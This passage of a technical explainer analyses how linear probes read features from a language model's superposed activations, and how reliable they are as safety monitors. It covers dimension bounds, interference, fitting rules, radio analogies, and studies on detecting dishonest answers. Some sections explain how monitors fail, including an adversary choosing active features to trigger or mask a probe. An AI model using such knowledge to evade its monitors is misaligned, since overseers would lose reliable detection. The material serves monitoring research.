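There are m features, so the probability that interference exceeds t on at least one of them is at most m times as large. Setting this bound equal to δ₁, with t = (1 − α)ε, and solving for d gives the formula.

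In the running example without noise, α can shrink to zero. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula then requires about 15,300 dimensions, while the worst-case construction with coin flips needed 2.2 million. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula covers up to 26 active features, compared with 4 under the worst-case certificate based on coherence.

For a single target, the multiplication by m is unnecessary. The same tail bound then gives

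d ≥ 2k · ln(2/δ) / ε²,

or about 4,200 dimensions. The total number of features has disappeared from the formula. With a trillion features instead of a million, reading all of them would take about 26,300 dimensions, while one target would still need 4,200. A monitor for one concept has to contend only with the features active on its input, however many others the layer can represent.

Reserving half of the tolerance for noise roughly quadruples the required width, even if the noise is small. Vompa points out that the variances of independent interference and noise add, so both count against the same tolerance. The calculation with 41 extra features is closer to what happens in practice than the two separate conditions.

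### How much the formula overstates

The tail bound is safe but loose. At a width of 4,096 with 100 active features, it gives a 1.2% chance that one feature's interference exceeds 0.5 in size, while the bell curve gives 0.14%. In Vompa's simulations with random directions, a bell-curve estimate was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

Li and colleagues determine the width at which reading every feature switches from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, as k and m/k become large. For coefficients of 0 or 1 and random Gaussian directions, it is

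d = k · (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

The two roots describe the extreme scores that a threshold has to separate. The lowest score among k active features is about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below 1, and the highest among m − k inactive ones is about √(2 ln(m − k)) standard deviations above 0. The layer must be wide enough to keep the lowest active score above the highest inactive one. Because inactive features are far more numerous, their extreme is further from 0 than the active extreme is from 1, so the best threshold lies above 0.5.

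In the running example, the formula gives about 6,900 dimensions with a threshold of 0.63. A threshold of 0.5 would raise the requirement to about 11,100. These figures are limits for large k. With only 100 active features, the chance of reading every feature correctly rises gradually as dimensions are added. Under the bell-curve approximation, probes on a layer with 6,900 dimensions would read all million features correctly on roughly four inputs out of five. Doing so on 99% of inputs would take about 9,300 dimensions, fewer than the 15,300 from Vompa's formula.

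Reading one target takes far fewer dimensions, about 2,200 for a probe with 1% false positives and 1% misses on a target of coefficient 1. So a layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough to read one target but too narrow to read everything at once.

### Targets made of two features

Some concepts a monitor is meant to detect may be combinations of features. Suppose a layer has one feature for dangerous pathogens and another for intent to cause harm, but none for the two together. A single linear probe can add the two representation vectors and fire when the score exceeds 1.5. Li and colleagues analyse such probes, which compute a logical "and".

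Probes for two features occurring together are much less reliable than probes for one feature. A harmless question about pathogens scores about 1 instead of 0, which is only 0.5 below the threshold, and the standard deviation of the interference is √2 times larger, at 0.22. In the running example, the probe wrongly fires on about 1.2% of inputs that contain exactly one of the two features.

Two separate probes do better. If the monitor raises an alarm only when both exceed 0.5, an input with only one of the features causes a false alarm only when the other probe fires by mistake, which happens 0.07% of the time. Li and colleagues find a similar advantage when every pair of features has to be read correctly. By their formula, one probe per pair takes about 20,600 dimensions, while reading each feature first and then combining the answers takes 6,900.

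### Ivanitskiy's theorem: fixed directions, random inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a theorem for fixed directions and varying inputs, as in a trained model, whereas Vompa's theorem assumes a fixed input and random directions. Each feature has a coefficient of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, so the average number of active features is k = pm. Each feature has its own threshold, equal to 0.5 plus the average interference on that feature.

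For unit vectors that form a tight frame, meaning that they cover all directions of the space evenly, the theorem guarantees that every feature is classified correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≤ d · (1 / (8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6).

Here μ is again the coherence. When μ is much smaller than 1/log m, the second term hardly matters and the layer can handle on the order of d/log m active features. This is the same law as Vompa's, in which d is of order k log m.

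At realistic sizes, the coherence term can leave the theorem with no guarantee. With a million features and a failure probability of 1%, the first term is 0.0065. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.12, which makes the second term 0.019. The difference is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any number of active features. Even for a tight frame with the smallest possible coherence, 0.0156, the theorem would cover only about 16 active features on average, while the worst-case certificate would cover 32. For a million features, the random-input guarantee covers more active features than the worst-case one only above roughly 10,000 dimensions.

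The theorem is weak here because its proof allows for a few very large overlaps coinciding, and because it covers all features at once. A single probe's error rate is easier to estimate. For almost every target, the squared overlaps with the other features average close to 1/d. If 100 of the other features activate at random, the interference again has a standard deviation of about 0.156. The error rates in the table therefore hold for one fixed layer too, provided features activate independently.

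### Why none of this contradicts the k² bound

Garg and colleagues' theorem requires one arrangement of directions to work for *every* set of k active features. Vompa shows that, for any given set, *most* arrangements work, although different arrangements may fail on different sets. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that one arrangement works for *most* sets. Neither of the last two results guarantees that a single arrangement works for every set.

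With about 10⁴⁴² possible sets of 100 features, an arrangement that fails on 1% of them still fails on 10⁴⁴⁰.

Vompa's tail bound can also be made to cover every set, but the required dimension d then has a k² factor again. The failure probability for each set must stay below 1% when multiplied by the number of sets. This adds the logarithm of the number of sets, roughly k ln(m/k) + k, to the logarithm in the formula for d. The formula multiplies that logarithm by k, so d is of order k² log(m/k). In the running example, d rises from 15,300 to about 830,000.

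Li and colleagues make the same point with an adversary who chooses the active features after seeing the directions. In the running example, the 100 largest positive overlaps with a given target average 0.062. Activating those 100 features gives the target a score of 6.2 even when it is absent. That score is 40 standard deviations above zero, using the standard deviation for ordinary inputs, and six times the signal from a present target.

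### Where the averaging breaks down

The low error rates depend on overlaps having random signs on the inputs that occur. The simplest check is whether a trained model's directions look random overall. For each of their 40 published matrices, Borobia and colleagues also computed the average squared interference under the best possible linear probes and compared it with the lower limit for a matrix of that shape. Random directions exceeded the limit by at most 0.05%, while the published matrices exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%.

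The departure is mild at that scale. A 20% increase in variance would raise the false-positive rate in the running example from 0.07% to 0.18%. The error rate may rise more for some features, since the excess comes from directions being spread unevenly. This excess appears to result from what the model has learned. In the one model for which the comparison was available, autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy exceeded the limit by less than 1% at all ten layers. But this average gives equal weight to every pair of features, including pairs that never occur in the same text, so it doesn't measure whether features that appear together tend to interfere in the same direction.

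Even if the directions are random, they stay fixed once training ends, so a combination of features that causes a false alarm will cause it every time. A rate of 0.07% then means that 0.07% of combinations always fail. Suppose a company's product inserts the same boilerplate text into each conversation, and a certain token in it always activates the same 100 features. Any given probe almost certainly won't fire on that token. But if the company runs 1,000 probes, on average 0.7 of them will, and any that do will fire in every conversation. Neighbouring tokens also share many active features. If two tokens share 90 of their 100, their interference has a correlation of 0.9, so pooling scores over many tokens removes less error than it would if the errors were independent.

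Correlations between features change the formula itself. For fixed directions, the variance of the interference over inputs is

Σⱼ Σₗ Cov(zⱼ, zₗ) · ⟨aₜ, aⱼ⟩ · ⟨aₜ, aₗ⟩,

where both sums run over all features except the target. If features are independent, only the terms with j = l remain, and random signs do their work. If features occur together and overlap with the target in the same direction, the other terms are positive and there are far more of them.

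Even a very small average overlap can cause many false positives. Suppose the 100 features active on one kind of harmless text have an average overlap of +0.005 with the target, which is a third of the size of a typical random overlap and too small to stand out in any single pair. Together, these overlaps shift the score by 0.5, so the probe fires on half of such texts instead of 0.07% of them. An average overlap of only 0.002 would still raise the rate to 2.7%.

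There are reasons to expect shifts of this kind. Shi and colleagues report that toy networks arrange correlated features close together or opposite each other, depending on the training data and objective. Features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference, and features that often occur together can have similar directions, which helps the network reconstruct them. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". If their directions are similar, a December text raises the score of a Christmas probe, which helps when the text is about Christmas but makes a false alarm more likely when it isn't. The same problem arises when a misuse monitor scores harmless texts on the topics that attackers ask about.

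Finally, averaging works only with many terms of similar size. The variance depends on squared coefficients, so one feature with a coefficient of 10 contributes as much to it as 100 features with a coefficient of 1. Adding such a feature to the running example raises the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.07% to 1.2%, on average over random directions. At a coefficient of 30, the feature's interference with a typical probe is about 0.47 in size, and for one probe in seven it exceeds 0.5 in the positive direction. Such a probe will fire on most texts that contain the strong feature, whatever else they contain. How unequal the coefficients are in real language models therefore matters as much as how many features are active. Interference from a single strong feature is also the easiest kind to remove, by using a probe vector at right angles to that feature.

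## What training a probe cancels and what it picks up

The error rates so far are mostly for matched filters, whose weights equal the target's representation vector. In practice nobody knows that vector, so developers collect activation vectors from texts with the target (positives) and without it (negatives), and use a fitting rule to choose the weights. A trained probe can do better than a matched filter because the rule can reduce the overlap between the weights and other features that vary strongly in the training data. It can also do worse, because the weights may pick up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts.

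### Three fitting rules

The simplest rule is the difference of means. It averages the positives, averages the negatives and subtracts:

b = μ₊ − μ₋.

With the additive model in place of the activations, and a target whose coefficient is 1 in every positive text, this becomes

b = aₜ + Σ Δⱼaⱼ + e, where the sum runs over every feature other than the target.

Here Δⱼ is feature j's average coefficient in positive texts minus its average in negative texts, and e is the sampling error from using a finite training set. If no other feature is related to the label and the examples are unlimited, the rule returns the matched filter.

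The formula also shows how a probe comes to respond to the wrong feature. Apart from small terms, its response to feature j is

⟨b, aⱼ⟩ ≈ ⟨aₜ, aⱼ⟩ + Δⱼ + ⟨e, aⱼ⟩.

Each term is a separate cause of false positives. The first is geometric overlap, the interference from superposition. The second is correlation in the labels. A feature that was more common among the positive training examples raises the probe's score even if its direction is orthogonal to the target's. The third is overfitting to chance patterns in the training examples. You can't tell from a single false positive which of the three caused it.

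The Fisher rule, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher and also known as linear discriminant analysis, corrects the difference of means for how activations vary:

b = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

S is the covariance matrix, which records how the d entries of the activation vector vary together among texts with the same label. Of all weight vectors, this one gives the widest gap between the two classes' average scores, relative to the spread of scores within each class.

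Logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, converts the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it largely determine the weights. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, its weight vector approaches the Fisher direction as the training set grows. A heavy penalty on large weights pulls it towards the difference of means instead.

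### Cancelling a strong interferer

Suppose one feature has an overlap of 0.2 with the target and a coefficient of 5 whenever it is active. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never overlap this much, but related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" might. In a matched filter, the interfering feature adds 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the score, as much as the target does. A text with only the interfering feature then gets the same score as a text with only the target, so no threshold can separate them.

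The remedy is to subtract 0.2 of the interferer's direction from the probe vector:

b = aₜ − 0.2aₛ.

The probe's response to the interferer is now 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, whatever the interferer's coefficient. Its response to the target is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, so it keeps 96% of the signal. Scaling the probe to bring the target response back to 1 makes its vector 2% longer than a matched filter, which raises the standard deviation of the interference from all other features from 0.156 to 0.159.

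The Fisher rule finds this subtraction without anyone naming the interferer. Let the ordinary features produce a variance v in every direction, and let the interferer add a variance s² along its own direction. If the target is unrelated to both, the mean difference is aₜ, and inverting S gives a probe vector proportional to

aₜ − 0.2 · s² / (s² + v) · aₛ.

The fraction is the share of the overlap that the probe removes. In the running example, v is k/d, or about 0.024. An interferer with a coefficient of 5 that appears in 1% of the training texts has a variance of about 0.25, ten times as much, so the rule removes most of the overlap. With unlimited training data the results are:

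| Share of training texts with the interferer | Share of the overlap removed | Score from the interferer alone (target = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 51% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.01 |

Training can cancel an interferer only if it occurs in the training texts, though it needs no label and doesn't have to occur together with the target. If it never occurs there, S contains no information about it, and the probe vector keeps its full overlap with it. Such a probe can pass every test on text like its training data and fail on the first text that contains the interferer, much as probes in simulations fail on new combinations of concepts.

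The Fisher rule does almost nothing to reduce interference from the many ordinary features. A feature with a coefficient of 1 that appears on one input in 10,000 adds a variance of only 0.0001 along its direction. A million such features raise the variance about equally in all directions, so S is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of S then leaves its direction almost unchanged. Training can therefore remove interference from a limited number of strong or frequent features, but the diffuse interference, which has a standard deviation of 0.156, remains.

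### The same problem in radio

Designers of mobile networks met this problem decades ago. In code-division multiple access, many phones transmit on the same frequency at once. Each phone multiplies its bits by its own signature, a list of N numbers, and the base station receives the sum. The signature corresponds to a representation vector, the signal strength to a coefficient, and N to the dimension d. A phone close to the station can drown out one far away, which engineers call the near–far problem. According to lecture notes from Rutgers, a matched filter breaks down with two phones when the interferer's amplitude times the overlap reaches the target's amplitude, as it does for the interferer with coefficient 5 and overlap 0.2.

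*Linear Multiuser Detectors for Synchronous Code-Division Multiple-Access Channels* (Lupas and Verdú, 1989) analysed a receiver that multiplies the matched-filter scores by an inverse of the matrix of overlaps between signatures. When the signatures are independent, each output responds to only one phone, just as the probes for "cat" and "happy" each responded to only one concept. This decorrelating receiver withstands strong interferers as well as the best possible receiver, which needs computation that grows exponentially with the number of phones.

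Fully cancelling a weak interferer loses some signal and removes little interference, so a minimum-error receiver instead chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error between the score and the transmitted bit. Madhow and Honig (1999), in *On the Average Near–Far Resistance for MMSE Detection*, note that this receiver becomes the decorrelating receiver as the noise vanishes. Likewise, the fraction s²/(s² + v) approaches 1 when v is small compared with the interferer's variance. The Fisher probe is the minimum-error receiver up to a scale factor, with text labels in place of bits. Engineers can fit the receiver adaptively without knowing the signatures of the interfering phones, just as a developer can train a probe without a list of the model's features.

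Madhow and Honig also calculated that cancelling J independent interferers with random signatures leaves, on average, a share 1 − J/N of the target's energy, where N is the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, cancelling 100 strong features would leave 97.6% and cancelling 1,000 would leave 75.6%, but cancelling 4,096 would leave nothing. So a probe can cancel hundreds of strong features and still keep most of the target's energy. A matched filter, by contrast, almost always fails when even one interferer has unlimited strength.

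However, radio receivers have two advantages over probes. A phone network can keep the number of phones with strong signals below N, while a layer in the running example has a million potential interferers. An adaptive receiver can also refit its weights when a new phone joins, but a deployed probe keeps the weights it learned in training.

### Poor estimates, good rankings

The gain from choosing weights freely looks enormous when we measure it by squared error. Shi and colleagues compare a tied readout, which uses the representation vectors themselves as probe vectors, with a free readout, which uses the best vectors available. They assume isotropic features: every coefficient varies around zero with the same variance, and no two are correlated. In units of that variance and without any residual, the total expected error over all m features is at least

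- m(m − d)/d for a tied readout with unit-length vectors;
- m − d for a free readout.

The first bound follows from the sum of squared overlaps that is also used to derive the Welch bound. The second holds because the matrix of overlaps between probe and representation vectors has rank at most d, and the closest such matrix to the identity leaves out m − d of the identity's m dimensions. A tight frame attains both bounds.

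In the running example, the average error per feature is 243 for the tied readout and 0.996 for the free readout. Always guessing the mean would give an error of 1, so a matched filter is a far worse estimator than a constant. The best linear fit explains only d/m, or 0.4%, of a feature's variance.

Neither number is a good measure of detection. For a tight frame, the best free probe is the matched filter multiplied by d/m, so it points in the same direction and ranks inputs in the same order. The 244-fold reduction in error comes entirely from shrinking the scores towards zero, and a monitor could undo that shrinkage by moving its threshold.

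The 0.4% is low because the target is rare. With 100 of a million features active, a typical feature is present on one input in 10,000, so its coefficient has a variance of 0.0001. The interference affects every input and has a variance of 0.024, about 244 times as large. But when the target appears, it raises the score by 1, which is 6.4 standard deviations of the interference, so the AUROC is above 0.99999.

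With 10,000 features active instead of 100, a linear fit would still explain 0.4% of the variance, because the target would be 100 times as common and the variance of the interference 100 times as large, but the AUROC would drop to 0.67. The original matched-filter scores explain 91% of the variance on a test set in which half the texts contain the target. The share of variance explained depends on how common the target is, so an excellent detector and a nearly useless one can both have a low value in natural text.

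### Probe vectors that don't resemble the feature

With one interferer at an overlap of 0.2, the trained probe still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the target's representation vector. The two vectors can differ much more. In the arrangement described earlier, Garg and colleagues add a shared part λa* to every representation vector and λb* to every probe vector. Their Proposition 9 shows that a large enough λ makes each feature's two vectors as close to perpendicular as desired, and that for any fixed λ a width of order k² log m is still enough. However, the width their proof requires grows by a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3.

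Training alone could produce a milder version of this arrangement. Suppose the only addition to each cᵢ is the shared part, so that each representation vector is cᵢ + 3a*, and about 100 features are active, give or take 10. A matched filter responds with 10 to its own feature and with about 9 to every other. Its interference averages around 900 and varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about 90, far more than the signal of 10. The shared direction is by far the strongest source of variation in the layer, so the Fisher rule removes nearly all of it. This leaves a probe close to cᵢ, with a signal of 1 and the same interference of 0.156 as before. The probe detects its target almost perfectly, although its cosine similarity with the representation vector is only 0.32.

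Limits on vector length rule out such cases. By Proposition 11, if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and every error is below ε, the cosine similarity between a feature's representation and probe vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 0.99, and any two features' representation vectors have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.15. With γ = 2, the first bound falls to about 0.25 and the second no longer excludes any value.

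A probe vector is therefore a poor guide to the direction that a model adds when a concept is present, which is the direction needed to strengthen or weaken the concept. For a Fisher probe, multiplying the probe vector by S recovers the difference of means, which estimates that direction better when no other feature is correlated with the label. Garg and colleagues apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, which have separate weights for reading a feature (the encoder) and writing it (the decoder). Researchers had debated which set contains the "true" feature direction, but on this account both can, because reading a feature and writing it can require different directions.

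### Cues that come with the label

Correlation in the labels can cause larger errors than geometry does. Suppose that attacks in a training set often have a certain layout, that a feature with a coefficient of 5 represents the layout, and that its direction is at right angles to the target's. Geometric overlap then plays no part. With unlimited training data from equally large classes, the score of a harmless text with that layout depends on how often the layout occurs on each side:

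| Layout in attacks / in harmless texts | Score with difference of means (target alone = 1) | Score with the Fisher rule (target alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 10% | 10 | 0.06 |
| 90% / 10% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 99% / 1% | 24.5 | 2.2 |
| 100% / 0% | 25 | 25 |

The difference of means gives weight to everything that differs on average between the classes, so it goes wrong even when the layout is only moderately correlated with the target. The Fisher rule discounts the layout as long as the layout also varies *within* each class, since that variation shows up in S. The discount is already weak when only a few texts in 100 break the correlation, and when none do, the rule can't separate the layout from the target. A threshold halfway between the classes would then flag every harmless text that has the layout and miss every attack that doesn't, but the probe would still score perfectly on a test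 set drawn the same way. Kale and Vishwanath's harmless look-alikes supplied the missing exceptions.

Real image classifiers behave similarly. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, a standard vision network, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. They then collected 50 false positives for each probe, such as images without horses that the horse probe classified as containing one. They trained a second probe with these false positives labelled as positive, so none of its training images contained the object. The original probes classified new images with an average accuracy of 81%, and the second probes reached 74%. The two probe vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sinks and toilets.

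Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the original probes rely heavily on correlated cues like pasture. The experiment's evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because picking images that the first probe scores highly selects for whatever that probe responds to, whether a correlated cue, a geometric overlap or an accident of the training sample. In any of these cases, a second probe trained on those images would partly reproduce the first.

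In their other test, which separates the causes better, they cut the objects out of the test images and pasted them onto random backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, and from 80% to 54% for difference-of-means probes, where guessing gives 50%. The pasted images look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop, but this probably isn't the main reason, because probes trained with outlines showing where the object was fell only from 63% to 59%. More training data helped the logistic probes, while difference-of-means probes did well with few examples and then stopped improving. Judging by the table, this may be because an average barely moves when one horse in 100 stands on a beach.

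### Noise in quiet directions

The Fisher rule and logistic regression both have a weakness that the difference of means avoids. To cancel interferers, they divide by variance, and the same division magnifies noise in directions where the activations hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out for probes that predict a number by least squares. They describe the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated. The weight along each direction is then

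w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty, a standard penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, λ is zero.

In a finite sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the target still has a covariance with it of about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along that direction and of the target. Dividing by the variance σᵥ² gives the direction a spurious weight of about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ approaches zero. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, the weight is about 0.01 when σᵥ is 1 and about 1 when σᵥ is 0.01.

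Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions per layer. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to read the person's birth year from layer 8. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had a covariance with the birth year within three standard errors of zero. The probe without a penalty explained about 95% of the variance on its training prompts and 62% on held-out prompts. A ridge probe explained 73% on its training prompts and 72% on held-out prompts.

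They also swapped the part of the activation along each probe's direction between two people and checked whether the model's answer moved to the other person's decade. Swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The ridge probe's direction lowered it to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically for such swaps lowered it to 6.4.

New prompts revealed the problem in Llama, but testing on new data won't always reveal it. In a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, the unpenalised probe put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance. Its error on new sequences was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but steering the model with the unpenalised probe had almost no effect.

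A monitor only has to read a concept, so a direction that the model never uses may still be good enough for it. The greater danger is that the probe's score is too sensitive to small changes in the activations. The variances that Emneby and colleagues report for Llama imply that the unpenalised probe's weight vector is at least 13 times as long as the ridge probe's. Random noise in the activations would therefore move its score at least 13 times as much, and on unfamiliar text a small change in a low-variance direction could do the same. Their theory covers numerical targets rather than logistic probes, but unpenalised least squares on yes-or-no labels gives the Fisher direction, so the same division by variance applies.

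The ridge penalty limits this amplification but also weakens the cancellation. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a yes-or-no label means proportional to the difference of means. In the cancellation example, an interferer in 1% of the training texts added only 0.09 to the score. With a penalty term λ/n equal to the interferer's variance, it adds 0.53. A good penalty is therefore larger than the variance of the quiet directions and smaller than that of the interferers worth removing. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best results on the swaps, which was a moderate one, whereas accuracy on the training data was always highest with no penalty.

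### A handful of positive examples

Developers may have only a few examples of the behaviour they most want to catch, such as a model deliberately deceiving its users, but any number of harmless ones. In the running example, each activation vector contains about 100 background features, whose vectors add up to a length of 10. Averaging n positive examples leaves the target vector, which has length 1, plus a random remainder with a squared length of 100/n. Averaging the negative examples leaves a similar remainder.

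A difference-of-means probe trained on 10 positives and 10 negatives would reach an AUROC of 0.84. Unlimited negatives would remove the half of the noise that comes from the negatives, the same reduction as doubling both classes, and raise the AUROC to 0.91. Starting from 100 of each, unlimited negatives would raise it only from 0.996 to 0.999.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found much the same pattern in language models. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails in the model Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negatives or with as many negatives as positives, and to detect dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives or equal numbers. These are the average changes from adding the extra negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC:

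| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The benefit did not carry over to text messages. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives and by 0.059 with 50 to 150. More harmless emails provide more information about how emails vary, but they contain none of the features peculiar to text messages.

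Tyagi and Heimersheim had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, write spam in the style of the real examples to serve as extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the real ones would have. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, apparently because the probes picked up the style of the generated texts. In the response formula, the artificial examples reduced the sampling error e but gave a style feature a large Δⱼ.

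The paper's title overstates what these tests show. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly. They warn that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

### Telling the causes apart

The three causes respond differently to changes in the training data, so a developer can tell them apart by retraining the probe. Adding examples from the same sources reduces sampling error but doesn't change label correlations. If the probe then gives fewer false alarms, overfitting caused at least some of the earlier ones.

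To keep a probe from relying on correlated cues, the training set needs examples in which the same cue appears with different labels, such as an attack and its clean twin. Each pair differs only in the target feature and its direct consequences, so Δⱼ is zero for every other feature. A difference-of-means probe trained only on such pairs would still not correct for geometric overlap. The Fisher rule and logistic regression can cancel the strong interferers among the features that vary from pair to pair, so an improvement after adding pairs doesn't prove that label correlation caused the earlier errors.

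The clearest sign of geometric overlap is an interferer that raises the score even though it was unrelated to the label in training. To test a suspected interferer, a developer can add varied texts containing it to both classes of the training data in equal proportion. If its effect on the score then disappears, a linear probe can cancel it at that layer, and the original training data were at fault. If many unrelated harmless texts still cause occasional false alarms after these steps, diffuse interference is a plausible explanation. If so, further training of a linear probe won't remove the false alarms.

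## Simulations in which the true features are known

In a simulation, a researcher chooses the representation vectors, the active features and their coefficients. The researcher makes each activation vector by summing the active features' vectors, weighted by their coefficients, and then tests a decoder on the results. Every error can be traced to particular features, whereas a developer whose probe raises a false alarm on a language model can only infer the cause from how the probe behaves after retraining. The researcher can also change one part of the setup at a time, for example by giving the decoder the true list of representation vectors.

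### Testing the bell-curve estimate

Vompa used simulations to check the typical-case error rates for matched filters. The settings covered 2 to 24 active features out of 512 to 4,096, widths of 64 to 512 dimensions and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9. Each combination got 40,000 trials with random directions, random sets of active features and coefficients of 1. A trial failed if any feature's score missed its true coefficient by more than the tolerance. Vompa compared the share of failed trials with a bell-curve estimate, using only settings with at least 100 failures (a failure rate of at least 0.25%), so that chance would distort the observed rate by no more than about 10%.

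The estimate was most accurate where failures were rare. It adds up the failure probabilities of all the features, so it counts an input several times if several features fail on it. In a layer with 512 dimensions, 4,096 features and a tolerance of 0.5, the probabilities add up to 0.016 when 6 features are active, and about 1.6% of inputs fail. When 12 features are active, the sum is more than 4, so it can't be a probability. It means four or five features fail on a typical input.

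Vompa also added random noise to the activation vectors. In the example with 6 active features, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each entry nearly doubles the variance of the scores. By the same estimate, the failure rate rises from 1.6% to about 94%.

Vompa drew the directions in these trials at random, so the close match confirms the arithmetic but can't show that a trained model's directions behave the same way.

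### Trained probes on less tidy features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulates more of the structure that researchers expect in real data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at once. A few features are common and most are rare. Some can be active only when a parent feature is active, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent are never active together.

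Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic probes for the 4,096 most frequent features and chose the best threshold for each. On new inputs from the same generator, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.9999, a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 96.8%. If all coefficients were equal, the typical interference in this layer would be 0.21 times the signal, compared with 0.156 in the less crowded running example. The bell-curve estimate for a matched filter gives an AUROC of about 0.999, so the trained probes made roughly a tenth as many ranking errors. They probably did better because the most frequent features cause much of the interference, and training can cancel the interference from those features.

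The probes also beat every sparse autoencoder in the test. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The probes had one advantage, which is that they were trained with labels and the autoencoders were not.

### Familiar features in new combinations

The probes in that test were trained and evaluated on the same mixture of feature combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues examined what happens when a target appears with features that never accompanied it in training.

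Their smallest case has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once and coefficients between 0 and 1. The probe must predict whether the target, feature 1, has a coefficient above 0.5. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together. Features 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data.

Suppose the three vectors stand 120 degrees apart, and the target's vector has length 2 and the others length 1. To be right on every mixture of features 1 and 2, the probe vector must be at right angles to feature 2's vector. In a plane, that leaves only one direction. Scaled so that the target counts at its true strength, the score is

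z₁ − z₃/2.

In training, feature 3 is never active with the target, so the score of a present target equals its coefficient, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every input correctly. On the new combination, feature 3 lowers the score by up to 0.5. The probe then misses half of the inputs with a target coefficient above 0.5 but has no false positives, so its accuracy is 75%. This matches the formula of Barin-Pacela and colleagues for these angles.

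The AUROC on the new combination is still 0.96. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would raise the accuracy there to 87.5% but would cause false alarms on the old combination of features 1 and 2.

A nonlinear decoder can avoid the mistake. The three vectors divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair of features. The decoder can identify the active pair from the sector that contains the activation vector, then solve two equations for the two coefficients. The layer therefore contains the information, although no single linear probe can read it for all three pairs.

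In the larger experiments, 10 features are active at once and the directions are random. Whenever the target is active in training, the other nine active features come from the first half of the feature list, while in the test they come from the second half. Features in the second half appear in training only in inputs without the target. All test inputs contain the target, with a coefficient above 0.5 in about half of them, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

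With 100 features in 47 dimensions, a linear probe reached about 68% on the new combinations. This is partly because the target has 49 possible companions in training, and a probe vector in 47 dimensions can be at right angles to as many as 46 of them. A probe that does this has almost no freedom left to reduce interference from the other 50 features. Crowding also accounts for part of the error. Even with random combinations, the bell-curve estimate suggests that the best linear probe would be right on only about 85% of inputs with the target active.

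The training data also contain a misleading correlation. Features from the second half occur only without the target, so the probe may learn to treat them as evidence against it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' other results suggest that this correlation does little harm by itself. When they trained the same kind of classifier on coefficients that a nonlinear decoder had recovered using the true representation vectors, it was about 97% accurate on new combinations. The classifier gains little from other cues once the target's coefficient is available separately.

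### Decoders that work in rounds

The decoder in that comparison was FISTA, a fast version of an older method called iterative soft thresholding. Both look for coefficients z that reproduce the activation vector while keeping most coefficients at zero. They do this by minimising

½‖h − Az‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|,

where λ sets the penalty on nonzero coefficients. Iterative soft thresholding starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats three steps:

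1. Subtract the current reconstruction Az from h, which leaves a remainder.
2. Take the inner product of the remainder with every representation vector, and add a fixed fraction of it to that feature's coefficient.
3. Move every coefficient a fixed amount towards zero, and set it to zero if it would cross over.

The first round amounts to a set of matched filters followed by a threshold. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder performs only one such round, with learned weights. Later rounds correct the first because they score only what the current estimate leaves unexplained.

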